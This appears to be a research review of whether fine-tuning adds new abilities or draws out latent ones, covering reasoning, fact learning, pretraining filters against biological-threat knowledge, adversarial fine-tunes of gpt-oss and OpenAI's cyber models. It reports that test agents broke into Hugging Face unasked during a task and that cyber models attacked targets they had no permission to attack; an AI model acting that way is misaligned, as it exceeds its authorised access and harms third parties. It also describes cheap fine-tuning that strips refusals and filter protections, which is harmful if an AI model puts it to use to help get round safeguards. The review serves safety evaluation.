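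Putting a few worked examples in a base model's prompt produced nearly all of the improvement that reinforcement learning did on GSM8K, but only about a third of it on MATH-500, a harder set of competition problems. On GSM8K, the model scored 39.6% unaided, 74.8% with the examples, and 76.0% after reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, the scores were 36.0%, 45.2% and 61.4%.

Longer training also seemed to do more than fix the format. When Du and colleagues trained for another 2,000 steps, lenient accuracy rose from 30.0% to 40.8%, which they call a modest but genuine gain in reasoning. The evidence is thin. The gain is about 11 points, but their confidence intervals for scores near 30% are about 16 points wide. The scores also measure accuracy on a single attempt, so without a pass@k comparison for the longer run, we can't tell whether the model learned to solve new problems or became more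 reliable on ones it could already solve.

#### Searching for information

Tool use might be different, because a model that searches for information must combine several steps, and each result affects what it should do next. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions using a search tool. The hardest questions needed two searches in sequence. To find the nationality of a film's director, for example, the model must first find out who the director is. Each model got 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt. The original model solved 77 questions at least once and the trained model solved 81, gaining five and losing one.

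Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning expanded what the model could do. Their results give this some support, because the trained model was slightly worse than the base model on a single attempt (33.5% against 36.3%) and did better only when given more attempts. Yue and colleagues had found the opposite pattern. But if training had no effect and each changed question was as likely to become solvable as to stop being solvable, a split at least as uneven as the observed five to one would occur about 22% of the time. Questions also changed on a control task that the training didn't cover. Of 100 mathematics problems attempted without a search tool, three became solvable and three stopped being solvable.

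A second set of questions, which needed two separate searches, also produced five gains and one loss. Together the two sets give ten gains and two losses, and chance would produce a split that uneven only about 4% of the time. The effect is probably real but small, and the evidence comes from one model and 200 training questions.

The claim that the original model couldn't have found the new solutions is harder to support. Sixty-four failures rule out only success rates above about 4.6%, with 95% confidence. Zhai and colleagues also describe the mechanism as "reweighting", meaning that training made the model favour the strategies it already used that more often led to correct answers. The trained model didn't learn to make longer chains of searches, since both versions stopped benefiting after two rounds. By the definitions used for add-ons, this looks more like eliciting rare behaviour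 than teaching.

A small fine-tune can remove abilities as well as add them. The same study used supervised fine-tuning to train another copy of the model on expert demonstrations for the same 200 questions. On the questions with sequential searches, that copy solved only 73, four fewer than the original model. It had largely replaced its own varied searches with the experts' narrower ones, and the number of different search sequences per question fell from about 40 to about 15.

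#### Adding outside help

Problems that a model never solves give reinforcement learning no signal, and these are where a new ability would matter most. The common method gives each attempt an advantage, which determines how strongly training encourages or discourages it:

advantage = (reward − average reward for the group) / spread of rewards in the group

If every attempt fails, every reward equals the average, and all the advantages are zero. (In practice a tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.)

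Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get past this by training the model on a few solutions written by a teacher model. They first had the model attempt each training problem 256 times to find the limit of its ability. They then fine-tuned it on the teacher's solutions to between 20 and 43 problems near or just beyond that limit. Finally, they ran ordinary reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. They repeated the cycle three times for each of five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

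Across three sets of mathematics problems, this training raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. Before the training, the five models had failed all 256 attempts on a combined 538 problems. Afterwards, they could solve 226 of those, but they failed all 256 attempts on about 38 problems that they could solve before.

This effect is much bigger than the one in the tool-use study, and the comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is useful. But because the teacher supplied solutions, the result doesn't show that reinforcement learning discovers new abilities by itself. It also doesn't show that the teacher supplied the missing mathematics. Each model saw only 60 to 103 teacher solutions, which is not much for learning to solve so many different problems. The teacher's instructions also required a check halfway through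 each solution and a look at an alternative method, and the models may have picked up those habits and applied them to mathematics they already knew.

Some of the base scores are also suspiciously low. One of the five models learned from DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, but scored 0% on a single attempt at the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and only 16.7% with 256 attempts. This could happen if the test cut off long answers. Training that made answers shorter or better organised would then look like an increase in reasoning ability. The paper also gives two different pass@256 figures for the trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same competition, 60% and 50%. The average gain could still be real despite these problems, but confirming it requires a test in which the base models perform normally.

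Karan, Chen and Du (2026), in *Finetuning with Sampling*, used outside solutions on a larger scale. They suspected that supervised fine-tuning often works badly because expert solutions look so different from anything the model would write. Their method rewrites each solution to suit the model. It aims for the distribution

p_C(x) ∝ p(x) if x keeps the expert's information, and 0 otherwise

where p(x) is the probability that the base model would write solution x unaided. To get there, the researchers cut a draft at a random point, show the base model the expert solution, and have it continue the draft in its own words. They keep the new version if the base model gives it a higher probability than the old one, and then repeat the process. After that, they fine-tune the model on the rewritten solutions in the usual way.

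Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on solutions rewritten for it raised its score on chemistry questions from 34.3% to 66.0%, compared with 61.8% for fine-tuning on the original solutions. The rewriting had to suit the model. Qwen reached only 57.3% when trained on solutions rewritten for Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, a model from another developer. The trained version of Olmo outperformed the base version even at the largest number of attempts. On some test questions that the base model never solved, the trained model succeeded up to 67.2% of the time.

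Karan and colleagues take this as evidence of fundamentally new capabilities. However, the 67.2% success rate is for the most extreme of 600 test questions, not a whole type of task. A jump from no observed successes to 67% is also compatible with elicitation, since the earlier idealised calculation produced an equally large jump from a very rare success. In addition, some of the questions are multiple choice. A model that never chooses the right option in many attempts is doing worse than guessing, which suggests a consistent mistake or a problem with the format. Correcting either could produce a large jump.

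Still, teaching is a natural explanation. The training set contained 1,800 chemistry problems with solutions written by GPT-5, a much stronger model, and those solutions could easily contain rules of chemistry that Olmo had never learned properly. The two studies with the largest gains at high k both used solutions from a teacher, while the studies that used only rewards found small or doubtful expansions. This fits Li and Liu's view that the source of the solutions matters as well as the training method.

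### Learning facts

Facts need separate treatment because a model can't work out an arbitrary fact by reasoning. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi, 2026) studies the code numbers that medical databases assign to terms. Ataxia, for example, has the code HP:0001251 in a catalogue of human symptoms and traits. Nothing about the word "ataxia" implies that number, so a model must have the association in its weights to recall it.

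Researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a rank-64 adapter to recall the codes for terms in a catalogue of gene functions. Before training, they asked the model for each code 50 times and counted a term as half known if at least one answer was correct. They then trained one version on 400 terms and tested it on 379 others that it had initially got wrong. Over 20 passes through the training data, only 22 of those 379 terms (5.8%) became correct, and most of the 22 had been half known. At any point in training, a half-known term was about 14 times as likely to become correct as one the model had shown no sign of knowing. Training on some facts brought out a few related ones, but rarely any that the model had shown no sign of knowing.

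Training on the facts themselves worked much better. In the symptom catalogue, the model started with 2.8% of 800 codes correct, and after 20 passes it had answered 71.9% correctly at least once. Earlier knowledge again made learning faster, with half-known terms taking about 3 passes on average and the others about 11. But the model eventually learned about 70% of the terms for which it had shown no earlier knowledge. A weak association can go undetected in fifty attempts, so some of these terms may have been latent too. It is very unlikely that all of them were, so this experiment is one of the clearest cases of a small fine-tune teaching new content.

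Picking out one of the catalogue's 18,961 entries takes about 14 bits, so all 800 codes would take about 1.4 kilobytes. By Thinking Machines' figures, a rank-64 adapter for this model has roughly 175 million parameters, so lack of space clearly didn't stop the model from learning the remaining 28%. The researchers note that longer training might have taught it more. The 26 bytes that greatly improved Qwen's mathematics could hold only about 14 of these codes. A tiny update can bring out a broad skill that the base model already has, but storing unfamiliar facts takes additional space for each one.

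A dangerous add-on trained on confidential measurements could therefore contain those measurements, but it would be much less likely to contain related facts that were in neither its training data nor the base model.

Fine-tuning also damaged existing knowledge. Of 43 gene-function codes that the model had known from the start, it got 24 wrong at some point during training. This was about 90% less likely to happen to codes in the training set than to codes left out of it. Karan and colleagues saw similar damage on a larger scale when they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical answers in the ordinary way. Its score on GSM8K, a math benchmark, fell from 91.8% to 36.4%. Comparing a specialist model with its base on one subject can therefore mislead readers about what the fine-tune did, though a drop like this doesn't prove that the arithmetic ability is gone from the weights.

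### Small adapters and large-scale post-training

These experiments used models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and fairly short training runs. A leading developer's post-training is a different undertaking, even though people call both a "fine-tune".

At least for reinforcement learning, storage capacity isn't the main limit on what a small fine-tune can add. Thinking Machines calculated that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model trained by reinforcement learning, learned from about 5.3 million attempts. At one bit per attempt, that is at most about 660 kilobytes, which would fit in a low-rank adapter, and Thinking Machines predicts that an adapter could reproduce the result.

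A long training run can still take a model far beyond what its base version would do in practice. Suppose a problem needs ten steps, and the base model can do each one but gets it right only 10% of the time. It would solve the whole problem about once in ten billion attempts, so no realistic pass@k test would find a success. If the developer trains it on shorter problems, where it sometimes succeeds, until it gets each step right 90% of the time, it would solve the ten-step problem on about 35% of attempts.

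Such a skill is latent under Li and Liu's standard of accessible support only for someone who can grade a very large number of attempts. The TinyLoRA result doesn't contradict this, because training thirteen numbers was enough to improve a model that had already been through its developer's instruction training, on problems it could mostly solve already.

Large-scale supervised training can also add far more information than rewards can. At Thinking Machines' rate of about one bit per token, a billion tokens of worked solutions would contain up to about a billion bits, nearly 200 times as much as the rewards in DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training. Much of that information would concern how the solutions are worded, but the rest could include a great deal of new knowledge, especially if the solutions come from human specialists, stronger models or experiments. With datasets of this size, a small adapter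 may learn less than full fine-tuning would, and it is much less safe to assume that the base model already knew everything.

Outsiders can rarely make these calculations for the newest models. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* notes that major labs don't usually publish even the number of tokens per attempt in their reinforcement learning. Without knowing the number of attempts, the size of the supervised datasets and the source of the solutions, an outsider can't tell from a specialist model's scores how much of its skill came from post-training. The developer has those records and can also test the base model directly.

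## Where does dangerous biological knowledge sit?

Much of what could make a model dangerous in biology is specific knowledge, and the experiment with medical codes showed that models rarely work out arbitrary facts they have never seen. A developer who leaves the dangerous material out of pretraining might therefore get a base model that lacks the knowledge, which makes biology the best case for the container picture. Leaving the material out also allows an unusually clean experiment, in which researchers train the same model with and without it, compare the two, and measure how much work it takes to add the missing knowledge.

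### Leaving the text out

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on 550 billion tokens. Their filter flagged documents containing at least two of 6,178 technical terms linked to biological threats. The strong version removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of the main pretraining data. The weak version did the same for most of training, but in the final stage a small classifier checked the flagged documents and could restore harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% as much computation as training.

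The researchers tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46%, so they dropped the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that presents each of the four options to the model separately and takes the one it rates most probable as its answer. Guessing scores about 25% on both versions.

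| | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat-related biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Threat-related biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

Filtering removed nearly all of the model's advantage over guessing when the answer options were hidden, but at most half when they were shown, perhaps because a model that knows ordinary biology can rule out some wrong answers. Filtering lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general ability, by at most 1.7 points. The question format doesn't explain the gap between filtered and unfiltered models. When the researchers trained one of each on nearly 99,000 ordinary multiple-choice questions, both gained about two points on the threat-related test, so the gap didn't change.

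O'Brien and colleagues stopped training the unfiltered model once it reached 50% on the full test, so they showed that filtering can keep a model from learning a modest amount of dangerous biology, far less than a leading model knows.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of threat-related scientific text over 10,000 steps. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Those later safeguards usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of them, circuit breaking, quickly stopped working even when the researchers fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles, from which the filtered models learned nothing about biological threats.

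The attack used about 0.06% as many tokens as pretraining. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one such run costs about $50. O'Brien and colleagues present the 10,000 steps as training that their models withstood, whereas Maiwald and colleagues treat them as roughly what an attacker needs to recover the lost performance. On either reading, computing power isn't the obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run a hundred steps could run a few thousand more, and they expect good training material to be the bottleneck. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make, and truly hazardous material would probably be harder to assemble.

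Better filters may make the removed knowledge harder to restore. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, because models can learn from short passages inside otherwise harmless text. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from occasional French sentences in English documents. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous biology and trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. An unfiltered model needed only one seven-thousandth of the computation to predict medical text as well as their largest token-filtered model did. With document filtering, the gap was about 30-fold. The 7,000-fold gap measures how far behind filtering left the model, but gives little indication of how much fine-tuning it would need to catch up.

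In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measured how much data an attacker needs to restore the missing knowledge. They filtered medical text out of pretraining and also repeatedly trained the model to predict such text poorly. To match an unfiltered model at 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as many tokens of medical papers as after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the $50 attack, it would still cost only about $1,000.

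#### Supplying the knowledge in the prompt

Models trained on filtered data can still use biological information supplied in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked each one with and without the abstract in the prompt. The filtered models did well when they had the abstract. Adding circuit breaking stopped them from using it, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

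This limit matters less if the attacker has to find the text first, since someone who can find the right paper can also read it. It matters more as models get better at searching and at combining what they find. The limit also suggests another kind of licensed add-on, made of documents with no extra weights. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a company running a filtered model on its own servers could connect it to a database of sensitive biology for trusted users only.

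### Models of genomes and proteins

Some biological models learn from sequences instead of prose. Evo 2, an open-weight model with versions of up to 40 billion parameters, learned to predict the next letter in a DNA sequence. Its developers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, such as animals and plants, out of the training data so that the published model would not help anyone design human viruses.

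Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested how well this held up by running BioRiskEval, a set of evaluations, on the 7-billion-parameter Evo 2. They first fine-tuned the model on most of the species in a viral genus and tested it on a held-back species. Within 50 fine-tuning steps, it predicted the unseen species' DNA about as well as it predicted harmless DNA of a kind it had trained on. That took 0.72 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, or about $3 at the $4 an hour that Maiwald and colleagues assume.

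Training helped less with more distant relatives. When the researchers held back a whole genus, 1,000 steps of training on the rest of its family reduced the model's uncertainty by about 20% in one case, but not to the harmless level. In another family, 2,000 steps made no significant difference.

Wei and colleagues also tested whether Evo 2 could predict how mutations affect viral proteins, by comparing its rankings with laboratory measurements. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, and 0 would be no relationship. Fine-tuning for 28.9 chip-hours, or about $115, raised the average correlation from 0.034 to 0.164, close to the score of ESM-2, a protein model whose training data included these viruses. The fine-tune recovered most of the ability that filtering seems to have removed, but the correlation is still weak. They say that Evo 2's abilities here are limited and not readily exploitable.

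Some of the signal may already have been in the base model. Without changing Evo 2's weights, Wei and colleagues fitted a linear formula to its internal activity, using 5,600 mutations with known effects. On about 148,500 other mutations, the formula's predictions reached a correlation of 0.159, nearly the same as after fine-tuning. They conclude that Evo 2 had encoded the knowledge despite the filter. But the labelled examples must account for part of this score, because the same procedure gives a correlation of roughly 0.10 with Llama 3.1 8B, a language model with no comparable training on DNA. Results were similar for predicting how lethal influenza strains are to mice, where Evo 2 reached 0.46 and Llama about 0.26. Evo 2 does seem to hold a latent signal, but a smaller one than its scores alone suggest.

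A month later, Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) had less success with the same model in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*. They fine-tuned it on 110 genomes of viruses that infect humans and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of letters the model is choosing between at each position. DNA has four letters, so guessing gives 4. On unseen viruses, the median perplexity fell from 3.83 to 3.55. A control fine-tuned on viruses that infect bacteria reached 3.73, and the difference between the two fine-tunes was not statistically significant. On a harder task, picking out mutations that help the COVID-19 virus escape antibodies, the fine-tuned model scored 0.59, where guessing scores 0.5 and a purpose-built tool scored 0.8. Black and colleagues had to shorten the stretch of DNA the model could read at once, so they may have underestimated what a better-equipped attacker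 could do.

Both studies lacked an unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison. Maiwald and colleagues made such a comparison for protein models. They trained their own models on the ESM-2 design, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins. In the largest models, filtering lowered the average correlation between predicted and measured mutation effects by 0.124 for viral proteins and barely changed it for other proteins. Fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored performance at every size. The most expensive case took 12 to 20 hours of H100 time, or $47 to $79.

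Recovery became more expensive as the models grew, and Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a real obstacle for much larger ones. Filtering also set larger models back further relative to unfiltered models of the same size, as Rathi and Radford had found for text. But the filtered protein models still got better at viral proteins as they grew, about a third as fast as the unfiltered ones, so a large filtered model isn't necessarily worse at them than a small one.

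#### Why sequences came back more easily than text

The main difference is how available the data is. The viral sequences that the developers left out are in public databases in a standard format, whereas an attacker who wants to restore threat-related text has to find it, judge it and clean it up.

The tests also differ. The simplest test of a sequence model is how well it predicts more sequence, which is what fine-tuning trains it to do. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on papers and then asked questions, so the models had to learn facts in one form and use them in another. Related viruses also share much of their DNA, so a model that has seen several species in a genus has already seen much of the next one, whereas facts in papers are less repetitive.

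The contrast is weaker than the studies' conclusions suggest, though. One team calls its filtered models tamper-resistant and another calls its own "not durable", yet both attacks cost less than $100. The largest protein models even needed more fine-tuning tokens than the text models, over a billion in the worst case compared with 305 million. Much of the disagreement is about how expensive an attack must be for a model to count as resistant.

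Computing costs also don't include the expertise an attacker needs, which is becoming easier to get. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, an analysis by the AI policy research group GovAI, says that filtering slows attackers down but doesn't block them when the data and weights are public. It lists help from general language models as one way to remove the safeguards from biological models. In that case, a general model with no viral sequences in its weights could still help someone put such sequences into another model.

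### Fine-tuning gpt-oss for harm

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it. They assumed an attacker who had strong technical skills and a computing budget in the millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. They trained the larger, 120-billion-parameter version with OpenAI's own reinforcement learning methods, producing one model for biology and another for hacking.

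The comparison was with o3, a closed model that OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

#### Biology

Wallace and colleagues trained the biology model on expert questions and on laboratory protocols with deliberate errors, and let it browse the web throughout. It beat o3 by one point on a test of practical know-how but did worse on OpenAI's three other biology tests. On four tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it averaged about the same as o3. It scored 3 to 5 points above the open-weight DeepSeek R1 when both could browse, but the researchers hadn't given R1 the same hostile training.

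They attribute most of the improvement to browsing and to the model no longer refusing. On long questions about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while human experts score about 20%. It scored higher than the experts once it stopped refusing and could browse. That rise could have happened without much new biological knowledge in the weights. Browsing is similar to the open-book condition in *Deep Ignorance*, except that the model fetches the text itself.

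The fine-tune did less where neither of these helped. The model stayed below expert level at finding errors in protocols, even though Wallace and colleagues had built a dataset specifically to improve this skill. Taking the most common answer from several copies of the model did not help either.

#### Hacking

The hacking arm works as a rough control, because gpt-oss never refused the hacking tests and browsing rarely helped it. Wallace and colleagues trained the model on 264 exercises from security competitions, which involve breaking into a system to find a hidden string of text. In 74% of its attempts, the model didn't try to browse, and in only 4% did browsing turn up something useful.

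After accounting for refusals and browsing, the training had almost no effect. Scores on professional-level exercises rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In five simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain several steps together, every model failed every time unless it received hints. Imitating a stronger model's successful solutions and choosing among several possible next moves added no more than four percentage points. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as running out of time, misusing tools and abandoning good ideas too early. gpt-oss had already been trained extensively in this kind of work, so a narrow fine-tune had little left to improve.

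#### What follows for stronger models

The study may offer little reassurance about fine-tuning stronger open models. If most of the biology gains came from removing refusals and adding a browser, then o3's level was roughly the limit of this base model. An attacker who did the same to a stronger base model would start from a higher level, without having to teach it any more biology.

Wallace and colleagues' finding about gpt-oss can't replace testing each new base model, because stronger models arrived quickly. In July 2025, the month before their study came out, OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, the first model it treated as "High" in biology. O'Brien and colleagues estimated that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to twelve months. At that pace, open models would have reached ChatGPT agent's level by the middle of 2026. Wallace and colleagues themselves warned that even small open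 models could reach "High" if progress continued.

gpt-oss also shows how little a mild filter does. OpenAI had removed some hazardous biology from its pretraining data and cut several other biology datasets by about half. Even so, the model did as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a model of similar general ability that hadn't had those cuts. A model that sees half as many biology papers still sees the same facts many times over. OpenAI also took this as a sign that attackers might gain little by training gpt-oss on more biology. But Wallace and colleagues, who added no further pretraining, say that putting the filtered documents back might help more than reinforcement learning did. That would be the obvious attack if the missing ingredient were knowledge.

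### GPT-Rosalind and the general models

OpenAI now sells access to GPT-Rosalind, which its *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes as a "frontier reasoning model built for life sciences research". OpenAI limits the model to approved users, including developers of defences against biological threats, selected American and allied government teams, and the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which works on vaccines. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory plans to use it to help screen altered enzymes. According to OpenAI's product page, companies can also apply to use the model for approved research, subject to a governance review.

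It is unclear whether GPT-Rosalind is more skilled than OpenAI's general models or only refuses less. The biodefense announcement sets out who may use the model and for what, but doesn't compare its scores or refusals with those of a general model. "Built for life sciences research" suggests extra training or tools, and the vetting would make sense if the model also answered questions that others refuse. OpenAI was more direct about its restricted cyber model, saying it had trained that model mainly to be more permissive.

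As with any add-on, settling the question would require comparing GPT-Rosalind with the general model with its refusals removed. Here, the general model would also need the same tools and databases. If GPT-Rosalind did better, that would show the extra training had improved something, though it might not have added new knowledge.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) weakens the case that the skill sits mainly in the specialist model. In that November report, the general GPT-6 models designed proteins that bind to chosen targets, which is ordinarily work for specialised biological models. Specialised models supplied some of the sequences, so the result came from both kinds of model working together. The general model could reason about what a design needed and write code, while the specialised models contributed patterns learned from sequences.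 Restricting GPT-Rosalind would affect neither the general model nor these specialised models, and developers usually release specialised biological models with open weights, as Maiwald and colleagues note.

Designing a protein that binds to a target is routine in drug research and far from making a weapon. But the report suggests that a general model can take on specialist biological work without being trained as a biology model.

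### Knowledge, reasoning and laboratory skill

Filtering works best on exact knowledge that comes from a small part of the training data. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is why filtering worked for them but has failed to stop models from producing toxic language, which requires no special facts. Results from protein models support this idea. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some viral families from the training data, the models got worse at those families but not much worse at the others. Filtering also did less harm to predictions of whether a mutated viral protein stays stable than to predictions of how well the virus would function. Stability depends partly on rules common to all proteins, which the model could still learn from non-viral proteins.

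Searching, reading and combining sources are general abilities that no developer could filter out without making the model much less useful. They accounted for much of what the biology version of gpt-oss could do, and let a filtered model use a paper it had not seen in training. As models get better at using sources, filtering out a published fact gives less protection.

It is harder to tell where laboratory skill comes from. In one test, Wallace and colleagues had scientists with doctorates write out procedures from their own work that weren't available online, then asked models to work out what had gone wrong. The original gpt-oss and the fine-tuned version both did significantly better than the other open-weight models, so much of this skill was already in the base model. It probably draws on general reasoning and a broad, ordinary knowledge of biology that developers would want to keep.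 But the test covers written diagnosis, which replaces only some of the experience a person needs to do the work in a laboratory.

The container picture therefore fits unpublished data best, because an attacker can't download that data and put it back into the model. Maiwald and colleagues reach a similar view about viral sequences and suggest controlling access to the data as well as to the models. That control would come too late for the many sequences and papers that are already public.

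## Is hacking skill in the specialised cyber models or in the general models beneath them?

Hacking depends less on scarce facts than biology does. Someone looking for a flaw in a program has to read code, work out how it could go wrong and keep trying after many failures, and developers want all of those abilities in a general model. OpenAI still released four specialist hacking models in 2026, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026). Each is a general model that was trained further, so comparing it with the original gives some idea of what the extra training did.

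### What OpenAI's four fine-tunes changed

GPT-5.4-Cyber came out in April. AlternativeTo's *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, its response to Anthropic's Mythos for cybersecurity* describes it as less likely to refuse legitimate security work and as adding binary reverse engineering, working out what a finished program does without seeing its source code. The drop in refusals is a change in willingness, but OpenAI may have either taught the model reverse engineering or merely stopped blocking it. General models have since learned the skill. On SRE-Bench, which tests it, noze's *GPT-6 Astra* lists GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's general model from July, at 55.9% on the first attempt and 68.7% within four. GPT-6 Astra, the general model that followed in September, scored 88.0% and 99.2%.

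The case of GPT-5.5-Cyber, from May, is clearer. OpenAI offered GPT-5.5 at three levels, under a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber:

- Ordinary users got GPT-5.5 with its standard safeguards.
- Approved defenders got GPT-5.5 with filters that let through more security work, such as analysing malware or checking that a repair holds. The filters still blocked requests to steal passwords, spread malware or attack other people's systems.
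- A smaller group got GPT-5.5-Cyber, the fine-tune, for work such as penetration testing, in which a client pays someone to try to break into its systems.

OpenAI showed how the access levels differed by giving them the same tasks. The first was to write a program demonstrating a flaw that was already public. At the standard level, the user got a warning or an offer of safer help, such as a tool that checks for vulnerable versions. For an approved defender, GPT-5.5 wrote the demonstration and tested it. Approval changed only the safeguards, so the skill was already in the general model. The second task was to run the demonstration against a live system. GPT-5.5 refused even for the approved defender, while GPT-5.5-Cyber did it. The general model could already do the hard part, writing a working demonstration, so the fine-tune mainly removed the refusal to use it.

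This fits OpenAI's description of the preview as mainly more permissive. An update in June seems to have added some skill. According to CyberMaterial, a security news site, the updated model scored 85.6% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws, compared with 81.8% for the preview. If the preview was about as capable as GPT-5.5, as OpenAI intended, the extra training added about four points.

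#### GPT-5.6-Cyber

In August OpenAI reorganised its access levels under the name Daybreak. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders the general model without the filters around it, and Daybreak Red gives them the specialist model. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) says the company trained the new specialist, GPT-5.6-Cyber, both to refuse less and to do better at certain tasks, including finding unknown flaws.

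The change in refusals was enormous. OpenAI measured how often each model completed requests for advanced security work:

| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, standard | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 95.0% |

Removing the outside filters made almost no difference to Sol, so nearly all of these refusals must come from the model's own training. Someone who looked only at this table might conclude that Sol can't do advanced hacking and that the fine-tune can.

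In OpenAI's tests, GPT-5.6-Cyber beat Sol on ExploitGym, which measures skill at turning known flaws into working exploits (programs that take advantage of a flaw). It was also better at finding new flaws in open-source software and judging how serious they were. It did worse on a test that combined an open-ended search with writing a report, which OpenAI attributes to its shorter, less detailed reports. Sol also did better on ExploitBench, a harder test of exploit-writing, when each model had 300 turns, but the gap narrowed at 600 turns.

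Two wins and two losses is a modest result for a model trained specifically for this work. OpenAI says the improvements came on some of the specialised tasks it had "directly trained for". Even these gains may overstate the new skill, because GPT-5.6-Cyber tends to reason at greater length than Sol, and longer reasoning can raise scores without any added skill. Refusals may also have lowered Sol's scores on some tasks, though they clearly didn't on ExploitBench.

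#### GPT-6 Cyber

The November fine-tune is the strongest candidate for added skill. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes it as trained to find and confirm exploitable flaws while staying within limits that the researcher sets. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*, reports OpenAI's claim that the model beats Astra at most security work, even counting only the requests that Astra accepts. That condition rules out the most obvious alternative explanation, that Astra does worse only because it refuses some requests.

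But the advantage seems to be small. Riley reports that Irregular, a security company that tested GPT-6 Cyber for OpenAI, found it broadly comparable to Astra except on long tasks with many steps, where it did better. Neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's own set of challenges. The difference on long tasks still matters, since real intrusions usually take many steps. The fine-tune may have taught new techniques, or it may have made the model more dependable at each step, which would be a change in access.

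OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on many servers, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, notes that this was more than five times as many as in a July study. The increase is weak evidence of what the fine-tune added, because the July study used GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Cyber also has a much stronger base model. To isolate the effect of the fine-tune, OpenAI would have to run Astra on the same code with the same budget.

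OpenAI also trained GPT-6 Cyber not to attack targets without permission. In July, agents in the company's test environments broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while pursuing an assigned task. OpenAI then built a test that gives a model a difficult assignment amid easy targets it has no permission to attack. Riley reports that GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked one of these targets in 5.51% of graded runs and GPT-6 Cyber in 0.07%. This is also a change in willingness, toward more caution. It reassures licensed customers, but anyone with the weights could try to train it away, as Wallace and colleagues did with the refusals in gpt-oss.

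### How much the general models improved

OpenAI's general models gained far more hacking skill between July and September than any of its fine-tunes had added. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* used FrontierCyber, a test in which a model attacks current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra solved about two and a half times as many challenges as Sol, another general model. Two months later, Irregular found a small difference between a general model and its fine-tune.

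The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran a longer test. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong security. AISI had planted a weak route in its earlier simulated networks for models to find, but it planted none in Zero Energy. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with the security firm SpecterOps, and that the National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

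| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber (Irregular) | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| ExploitGym (noze) | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 version (noze) | 11.5% | 39.0% |
| Zero Energy (AISI) | no attempt | all 11 completed runs |

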